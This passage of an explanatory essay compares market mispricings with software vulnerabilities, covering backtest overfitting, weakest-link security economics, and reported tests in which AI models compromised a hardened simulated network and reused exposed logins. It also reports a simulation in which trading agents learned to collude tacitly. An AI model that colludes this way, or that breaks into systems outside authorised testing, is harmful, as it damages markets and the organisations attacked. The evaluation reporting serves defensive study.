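| After publication | 0.42% | 5.2% |

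The 26% fall is an upper limit on how much of the original return was luck, since some traders may have learned of the pattern before publication. The further fall of 32 percentage points is McLean and Pontiff's lower estimate of the effect of publication. Other evidence suggests that trading caused this further fall. After publication, people traded the affected shares more and took larger short positions in those with low predicted returns. Returns also stayed higher for anomalies concentrated in shares that are risky or expensive to trade. Returns still fell by 53% after the researchers allowed for a general decline in anomalies over time, so that decline doesn't explain the result.

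Competition removed these opportunities slowly. On average, a study was published 56 months after its data ended, and returns fell little further in the first two years after publication. The largest falls came in the third and fourth years, although estimates for single years are imprecise. Known exploited vulnerabilities are patched faster, with Verizon reporting a median of 43 days.

The size of the effect is also disputed. *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* (Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen, 2023) cites one study that found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States, and another that put the US decline at 12% after correcting for bias.

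### Whether the anomalies were real

Some anomalies that seemed to disappear may never have existed. *Replicating Anomalies* (Hou, Xue and Zhang, 2020) retested 452 anomalies while limiting the influence of very small companies. Of these, 65% failed the usual statistical test, which a pattern with no real effect has a 5% chance of passing. With a stricter threshold that allows for the number of patterns researchers have tried, 82% failed.

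Jensen and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion, and they show which choices account for the difference:

| Test | Share of anomalies that pass |
|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues' usual test | 35% |
| With Jensen and colleagues' data and methods | 55.6% |
| Without patterns that the original studies didn't find significant | 61.3% |
| With returns adjusted for market risk | 82.4% |
| With a common correction for testing many patterns | 75.6% |

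When they replace that common correction with their own method, which pools evidence from related patterns, the share returns to 82.4%.

Adjusting for risk accounts for the largest single step, from 61.3% to 82.4%. A strategy that buys steady shares and short-sells volatile ones tends to lose money when the whole market rises. If it breaks even over a long rise, its raw return is zero, but it has done better than expected for its risk. Since an anomaly is by definition a return beyond the reward for risk, Jensen and colleagues have the better argument on this point. Two of the three also work for AQR, a fund manager that may use such strategies, so they have a commercial interest in the answer. Hou and colleagues found that even the anomalies that passed were much smaller than the original studies had reported.

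Much of what the searchers found was due to chance if Hou and colleagues are right. But if Jensen and colleagues are right, most of the opportunities were real, and many stayed partly exploitable for years despite competition.

### Backtests as simulators

A backtest simulates how a trading strategy would have performed on past prices. As in a physics simulator, a search can run a huge number of trials, each of which takes little compute and returns an exact score. The usual score is the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of that return.

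Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculated how high a score luck alone can produce. Over *y* years, the annual Sharpe ratio of a strategy with no skill varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√y, or 0.45 for five years. If someone tries N independent strategies of this kind, the best one will score, on average:

best Sharpe ratio ≈ m(N) / √y

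Here m(N) is the average value of the largest of N random draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. For 1,000 draws it is about 3.24, and dividing by √5 gives 1.45.

| Strategies tried on five years of data | Average best Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.18 |

A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1.45 and a volatility of 10% in a backtest earned 14.5% a year more than a risk-free investment. Its expected Sharpe ratio in live trading is still zero, and its chance of scoring at least 1.45 again over the next five years is about 1 in 1,700. Every backtest uses the same past prices, so a search can fit their random patterns as reliably as Sims's creatures exploited the errors in his simulator. Future prices contain different random patterns, so the strategy fails for much the same reason that a simulator exploit fails on a real robot.

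Real strategies often resemble one another, so 1,000 variations may amount to far fewer independent tries. But Bailey and colleagues point out that analysts rarely report how many variations they tried, so investors cannot correct for that number.

Backtests also usually leave out the effect of the strategy's own trades on prices. In the example of the $90 share, a simple backtest might assume the trader could buy 200,000 shares without moving the price, and record a profit of $2 million. In the real market, buying that many would push the price to $110, so the trader would pay an average of $100 for shares worth $100 and make nothing.

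Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2018) summarises the performance of 215 strategies that 17 investment banks developed and promoted. The median Sharpe ratio fell by 73% between the backtest and live performance. Only 18 strategies did at least as well live, and 65 had negative Sharpe ratios. The most complex strategies had the largest falls, as one would expect if their extra rules had mostly fitted chance patterns in the backtest data.

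*All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared backtests with later results for 888 strategies from the trading platform Quantopian. According to LeCompte's *In-sample vs. Out-of-sample Performance of 888 Trading Strategies*, single measures from the backtests explained only 1–2% of the variation in later performance. But the later period lasted only about eight months. Over that time, luck alone gives the annualized Sharpe ratio a standard deviation of about 1.2, so even a backtest that measured skill perfectly would have predicted these results poorly.

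Live trading is a slow way to find out whether a strategy works. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs about 16 years of trading before its measured ratio is two standard deviations above zero. A program that attacks a copy of a smart contract can check within seconds whether the attack made money.

### Trading with AI

AI makes trading strategies easier to invent, which increases both the chance of finding a real opportunity and the number of strategies that do well in backtests only by luck. Guecioueur (2023) studied investors on a platform that let them build machine-learning algorithms into their strategies. Investors could benefit substantially from the algorithms, but results on new data varied widely, even among investors who gave their algorithms exactly the same information.

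Language models make backtests harder to trust. A model trained on text written up to 2025 may remember which companies did well in 2020, so it can do well in a test on 2020 prices by remembering rather than predicting. Researchers who test models on old smart-contract thefts have the same problem. A fair test has to use prices from after the model's training data ends, and a new model has only a few months of them. Firms with a profitable model also have a strong reason to keep it secret, so published results may understate what AI can do.

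Better AI traders will not necessarily make prices more accurate. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) put trading programs that learn by trial and error into a simulated market. The programs could not communicate and had not been told to cooperate, but they learned to trade less aggressively than competitors normally would. This raised their profits and made prices less accurate. Real markets have many more kinds of trader, any of whom could profit by breaking such a pattern, so the result suggests a risk mainly in markets dominated by a few similar programs.

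### Why some opportunities remain

Traders can correct a price only if they can hold their positions long enough. In 1997 the economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny pointed out that professional traders mostly use other people's money, and that those people may withdraw it after a loss.

Suppose a fund has $10 million from clients, borrows another $40 million, and spends it all on shares that cost $90 and are worth $100. The price then falls to $81. The gap has grown from $10 to $19, so the opportunity is almost twice as good, but the fund has lost $5 million, half of its clients' money. If the clients leave and the lenders ask for repayment, the fund has to sell at a loss, which pushes the price even further below $100. This risk also helps explain why McLean and Pontiff found higher remaining returns in shares whose prices swing unpredictably.

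Other opportunities last only an instant but keep recurring. When a share's price changes on one exchange, offers at the old price may remain briefly on another, and fast traders race to take them. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill identified the winners and losers of these races from messages sent to the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to trade. A race occurred about once a minute for each of the largest companies' shares and typically lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Each race was worth very little, but the researchers estimated that together such races are worth about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

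Competition therefore removes each of these opportunities almost instantly, but new ones keep appearing. Someone who inspected the market at a random moment would find almost nothing to exploit, and a trader without the fastest equipment would earn nothing from the races.

### Bad prices that nobody can exploit

A system can work badly and still offer no easy profit. In his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of a housing boom. Optimistic buyers bid up the price of houses in a town, while better-informed investors expect prices to fall. Prices stay too high because the investors can't profit from what they know, which would require borrowing a particular house, selling it and buying it back later. Underpriced houses are much rarer, since anyone who notices one can buy it.

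Yudkowsky also argues that the Bank of Japan cost the country trillions of dollars by creating too little money before 2013. He thought he could see the mistake but not profit from it, because share prices rose as soon as investors learned that the policy would change. *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* (Barnett, 2023) disputes the growth figures behind this example. Apart from the fall during the global financial crisis, Japan's output had not been shrinking before 2013, and Barnett sees no clear change in its trend afterwards. Hausman and Wieland (2015) found that the new policy weakened the yen and raised share prices but had muted effects outside financial markets. So the evidence that investors reacted is much stronger than the evidence that Yudkowsky had spotted a trillion-dollar mistake. The housing example supports his distinction on its own.

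The Double Irish tax loophole stayed open for years after it became widely known, partly because no outsider could make money by closing it. Traders also have little reason to remove a weakness that could damage a market but offers no profit.

### When competition removes a flaw

Competition corrected the price of the $90 share because the trader had enough money to act and the gain was larger than the cost of the research. Buying the share also raised its price, and one correction was enough because everyone traded at that price. In software, exploiting a flaw doesn't remove it, and fixing one copy doesn't fix the others.

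| Condition | Mispriced share | Software vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| The gain exceeds the cost of searching | True for large mispricings | Often true, and AI is lowering the cost |
| Searchers can act on what they find | True if they have enough money and can buy or short-sell the share | True for attackers, while honest outsiders usually have to report it and wait |
| Using the opportunity shrinks it | True, because buying raises the price | False, because the faulty code stays the same |
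| One correction reaches everyone | True, because traders share a market price | False, because each owner has to install the patch |

The flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software worked as well for the sixth group of attackers as it had for the first. Opportunities in a stock market shrink as traders compete for them, so the sixth trader to exploit one would make much less profit than the first.

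Traders also have more reason to hurry than attackers do. A trader who waits may lose the whole profit to a rival, so the best course is to trade at once and continue until the gap closes. An attacker with a zero-day can gain more by using it rarely, because each attack gives defenders another chance to notice it. Competition among attackers can push them to act sooner, but the flaw generally remains until a defender sees the attacks and writes a patch. Some intruders do close the hole on machines they break into, but they do it to keep rivals out and still control the machines afterward.

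Bounties make software more like a market by paying people who find flaws and get them removed, but the payment has to compete with what they could earn in other ways.

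## When a single flaw is enough

A company that overlooks one vulnerability may lose control of its whole network, whereas a trader who overlooks one mispriced share misses only the profit on that trade. An attacker may need only one way in, and a large organisation has so many machines that at least one is likely to have an exploitable flaw, even if such flaws are rare. What the attacker can do once inside depends on the network's internal defences.

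### The chance of at least one usable flaw

Suppose a company has *n* machines and each has a usable flaw with probability *p*, independently of the others. None of the machines has one with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one follows the same formula as in the game and payroll example:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the probability *p* that a machine has a flaw is 0.001, a company with 10,000 machines has a 99.995% chance of having at least one flawed machine, although it would have only about ten on average. With 1,000 machines, the chance would still be 63%. A company with 10,000 machines would have to reduce *p* to about one in a million to get the chance below 1%. The same arithmetic applies to people. If a phishing email fools 10% of staff, sending it to 44 of them has a 99% chance of fooling at least one.

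Some real machines are more likely than others to have a flaw, and for a given average, this variation raises the chance that at least one machine has a flaw. For example, if 100 machines each have a 1% chance of a flaw, the chance that at least one has a flaw is 63%. If 99 are flawless and the other is an unpatched server that certainly has a flaw, the average is still 1%, but the chance is 100%.

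### Shared software and shared passwords

The formula also assumes that flaws in different machines are independent. Suppose that all 10,000 machines run identical software, which has a usable flaw with probability 0.001. Either every machine has the flaw or none does, so the chance of at least one flawed machine is 0.1%. With 20 kinds of software, each used on 500 machines, the chance is about 2%. The average number of flawed machines is ten in every case, but with identical software a single flaw lets the attacker into all 10,000.

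Shared software therefore makes a break-in less likely for a given *p*, but far more damaging. The repeated discovery of flaws in Firefox suggests that *p* is unlikely to be as low as 0.001 for a large program that attackers have good reason to search.

Shared passwords help an attacker spread after the first break-in, but they don't change the chance of that break-in. Suppose one administrator's password opens 50 machines, and an attacker who gets into any of them can steal it. The chance that the attacker gets into a given machine rises from 0.1% to 4.9%, because a flaw in any of the 50 is now enough.

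AI models already use passwords in this way. In summer 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

### One attacker against a well-funded defender

*Why Information Security is Hard*, Ross Anderson's 2001 paper on the economics of security, uses an invented example to show why it is difficult for defenders to find every flaw first. In it, Windows 2000 has a million bugs, and a tester takes a billion hours on average to find any given one. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer. He has a day job, so he can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who defends the computer, has 10 million hours of testing a year to draw on.

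In Anderson's example, an attacker named Paddy finds one bug in a year, while a defender named Brian finds 100,000 but has just a 10% chance of having found Paddy's. After ten years Brian will have found that bug, but Paddy will have found nine more, and Brian is unlikely to know about all of them.

Anderson's assumptions imply a worse result for Brian than Anderson gives. If each of a million bugs is discovered at a rate of once per billion hours, ten million hours yield about 10,000 discoveries, not 100,000. The chance that Brian has found Paddy's bug is therefore 1% after one year and less than 10% after ten.

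The example's result depends on how similar the two searches are. They will overlap more if some bugs are much easier to find than others, as in Rescorla's calculation, and Brian's work will then protect the army better than calculated. But Echo's three AI models mostly found different flaws in the same software, which is closer to what Anderson describes.

Anderson considers three possible ways around the attacker's advantage. First, perhaps only 1% of the bugs affect security, but Paddy could then recruit 100 volunteers and still need far fewer hours than Brian. Second, one repair might remove a whole class of bugs. If half of the dangerous ones come from programs writing past the end of a block of memory, a better compiler might eliminate that half. Third, engineers could make the part of the system that enforces security small enough to check completely, but Anderson doubts that software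 makers would do this, because it would make applications harder to write.

The second and third ways out don't require defenders to find individual bugs before attackers do. Formal verification has since produced small components with no flaws of a specified type, and Mozilla now believes that defenders can also beat attackers by finding every defect.

### Protection set by the least careful party

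The owners of connected systems often have different reasons to protect them. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer analysed how the supply of a shared good depends on how people's efforts combine. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Hal Varian applies this analysis to computer systems, using a city wall as an example. If the wall's strength depends on all the work put into it, safety depends on the builders' total effort. If the enemy can climb over the lowest stretch, safety depends on the builder who did the least, the "weakest link". If there are several walls and only the highest matters, safety depends on the best effort by a single builder.

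In Varian's model, each party pays *c* for a unit of effort and gains *v* if the system works. In the weakest-link case, extra effort by one party achieves nothing unless the others match it. The party with the lowest *v*/*c* therefore sets the level of protection for everyone.

Suppose a bank and a small supplier share a network, and an attacker can reach both through whichever is less protected. A break-in would cost the bank $1 million and the supplier $20,000. Each unit of security effort costs $10,000, and the chance of a break-in is e^(−x), where *x* is the smaller of their two efforts. Considering only its own costs, each would want to reduce that chance to the cost of a unit of effort divided by its loss from a break-in. That is 1% for the bank and 50% for the supplier. The actual chance is 50% because the supplier makes the smaller effort.

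If protection depended on total effort instead, the bank would make all the effort and the chance would be 1%. In the weakest-link case, the best result for the bank and supplier together is a chance of about 2%. They would have to spend about $65,000 more in total to reach it, but their expected losses would fall by $490,000. The bank would do better to pay for the supplier's security than to add more of its own.

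The law can also encourage the supplier to do more. Varian shows that making parties pay whenever the system fails does not generally produce the right effort in the weakest-link case. A negligence rule works better. Under this rule, a court sets a standard of care, and anyone who falls below it pays for the others' losses.

Anderson gives an example of how liability changes behaviour. When American customers disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove them wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, customers had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. American banks spent less on security but suffered much less fraud.

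In Varian's model, adding members to a group doesn't change its reliability if everyone has the same costs and benefits. If costs differ, reliability falls as the group grows, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with a very high cost of effort. Under the probability formula, reliability falls with each extra machine even if all the owners are equally careful, because each one is another chance for something to go wrong.

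### Layers of defence and the risk of detection

In a well-designed network, a flaw at the edge does not necessarily give an attacker access to everything. Gaynor, in *The worst truism in information security*, argues that defenders only need to make a system more expensive to break into than it is worth, not invulnerable. Dividing a system into isolated parts forces an attacker to combine several flaws, and monitoring gives defenders more chances to stop the attack.

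The calculation that favours attackers at the edge favours defenders inside. If an attack takes five steps and each goes unnoticed with an independent probability of 0.7, the whole attack goes unnoticed with probability:

0.7⁵ = 0.168, or about 17%

This is only the chance of staying hidden. The attacker also needs a usable flaw at each step. But detection at one step is not always independent of detection at another. If one monitoring program watches all five steps, and there is a 70% chance that it cannot recognise the attacker's tools at all, the attack may go unnoticed 70% of the time.

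A 17% chance of succeeding unnoticed is also better for attackers who can choose among many victims, because they don't need to rob any particular company. An attacker who tries four companies with defences as good as the first's has a 52% chance of succeeding unnoticed at least once.

Real organisations do not always notice intruders. Red teams, which attack organisations with permission to test their defences, broke into two critical infrastructure operators for CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. In both cases, they gained control at the level that manages accounts across the network. According to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026), only one operator's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion. Two organisations are too few to give a rate, but the extra steps gave no protection at the one that detected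 nothing.

Varian's model of attackers and defenders supports Gaynor's emphasis on cost. If effort costs the defender less, relative to what is at stake, than it costs the attacker, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep them away. If it costs the defender more, the defender has to make the greatest possible effort and the attacker keeps trying. Cheaper attacks can therefore lead attackers to keep testing a defence that used to discourage them.

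### A flaw that leads to the attacker's goal

Most flaws do not help with a particular goal, such as stealing a drug company's research. If a fraction *g* of usable flaws leads to the goal, the chance of at least one suitable flaw becomes:

1 − (1 − pg)ⁿ

With 10,000 machines and *p* at 0.001, the chance that at least one flaw exists is 99.995%. The chance that at least one leads to the research is 9.5% if one usable flaw in 100 does, and 1% if one in 1,000 does. Shared passwords raise *g* because they connect machines that would otherwise give no route to the research. Combining flaws also raises *g*. For example, an attacker with a stolen login could use one of the Linux exploits that OpenAI's agents wrote to take full control of the machine.

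The security company Irregular gives AI models specified objectives on real software and hardware. According to its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved 63% of the easy objectives, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model achieved any in the top category, "elite". A model that finds many vulnerabilities may therefore still fail to get the result an attacker wants, though models are quickly getting better at this.

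### A hardened network with no planted way in

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks. In most of these tests, the designers plant flaws that form a route to the goal, so the results measure skill, not how often a route exists. Its hardest network, Zero Energy, has no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

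The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The models had to gain administrative control of the research systems without human help.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
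| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The times and costs come from Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The counts come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), which explains that an unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

Several conditions made the task easier than an attack on a well-defended company:

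- AISI had turned off the safeguards that limit the models' help with hacking in public use.
- The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no people or AI responding to alerts.
- A mistake in the set-up gave the models more starting access than AISI had intended.
- One of Windows' built-in defences was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards.

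Other conditions made an attack harder. Zero Energy was small, with no real users to deceive and none of the forgotten old equipment that many companies own. It also had no cloud services, which most companies use and which could help or hinder an attacker.

Twelve successes in 12 runs are good evidence of the model's skill on this network. If its true success rate were below about 78%, it would succeed in all 12 runs less than 5% of the time. The runs also show that expert design and review can leave a route open, at least to a model that starts with the extra access. But because they all used the same network, they cannot show what share of hardened networks contain a route.

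Small improvements at each step may explain why the models, which had been failing, began to succeed every time. AISI's earlier network, The Last Ones, was weakly defended and took 32 steps to compromise. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. If every step had the same independent chance of success, a chance of about 96% per step would give a 30% chance of finishing. At 99% per step, the chance of finishing would be 72%, and at 99.9% it would be 97%.

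The tests do not measure how well a model can stay hidden. AISI acknowledged that its earlier networks lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts. Zero Energy had more protection, but still had nobody to respond to attacks. If a real company had a 30% chance of noticing each of an attack's five steps and stopped every attack it noticed, about one attempt in six would succeed. Detection would therefore stop most attacks on any one company, but at $168 per attempt, an attacker with enough similar targets would still spend only about $1,000 per success.

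### Growing investment on both sides

The company's own staff can also use the model to attack their network and repair the flaws it finds. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) examine whether easier searches help attackers or defenders more, and what happens when both sides increase their investment together. They measure the balance as the defender's investment divided by the smallest investment that gives an attacker a chosen level of success. A higher ratio means that attacks are easier.

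In Garfinkel and Dafoe's simple models of ground invasions and of attacks with undiscovered software vulnerabilities, growth in investment favours attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high. At first, extra resources help attackers reach places that defenders have not covered. Later, defenders cover nearly everything and few gaps remain. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a border wall. A wall that covers the whole border is much more than twice as good as one that covers half, because an army can march around the shorter one. In the Second World War, Germany went around France's Maginot Line, which did not extend along the Belgian border.

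Anderson's example produces the same pattern if Paddy and Brian both multiply their hours of testing by *s*. Paddy then finds about *s* bugs a year, and Brian misses any given bug with probability e^(−s/100). The number of bugs that Paddy alone knows about is roughly:

s × e^(−s/100)

| Increase in testing by both sides | Bugs that Brian misses, out of a million | Bugs that only Paddy finds |
|---|---|---|
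| None | 990,000 | 1 |
| 10 times | 905,000 | 9 |
| 100 times | 368,000 | 37 |
| 1,000 times | 45 | 0.05 |

Paddy's advantage grows until both sides do 100 times as much testing, then falls sharply, while the ratio between their efforts stays at 10,000 to 1. A defender who concluded from the first three rows that more searching only helps attackers would stop just before it started to help defenders.

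The collapse is less complete if some bugs are obscure. Suppose one bug in 100 takes 100 times as long to find. Paddy's chance of finding a bug that Brian has missed then has a second, much lower peak of about one in three when both sides do 10,000 times as much testing. The calculation also assumes that programmers add no new bugs and that Brian's repairs reach the army's computer at once. If the repairs are delayed, Paddy can use bugs that Brian found long ago.

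### AI in attack, detection and response

Evidence from 2026 fits the early part of this pattern better than the later part, but it does not identify the turning point. In September, Martin reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates and that nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that AI was helping people find and fix vulnerabilities faster than ever. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation.

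Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that organisations in several sectors had reported incidents and that none of the attacks used new kinds of weakness. This resembles the first stage that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe, in which cheaper attacks reach more of the places defenders neglected. But existing attackers switching to AI tools would also produce such a rise, so it does not prove that defenders are losing more often.

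Defenders may also find it harder to turn extra computing power into protection. Dave Chismon, one of the NCSC's technology chiefs, argues that attack suits automation because it is obvious whether an exploit worked, whereas defence often has no clear sign of success. A mistaken response can also cause the damage it was meant to prevent, for example by blocking a connection the business needs. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it, and that organisations should not yet rely on AI agents to defend them.

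This is an expert's argument and does not measure how quickly AI-assisted teams stop intruders. It also applies more strongly to response than to detection, because a program that only reads activity logs and alerts a person cannot disconnect a hospital by mistake, though too many false alarms can exhaust the people who check them. The NCSC recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat information. It has also published a framework for judging which actions to automate, based partly on how much damage an action could do and whether someone could reverse it. The agency is building a system called Cyber Shield, in which AI agents are meant to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure.

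If defenders noticed each step of a five-step attack 50% of the time instead of 30%, the chance that the attack stayed hidden throughout would fall from 17% to 3%. But defenders also have to act on alerts in time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours to take over AISI's network. If a similar attack set off an alert at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody read it until Monday morning, the attacker would have had control for about two days.
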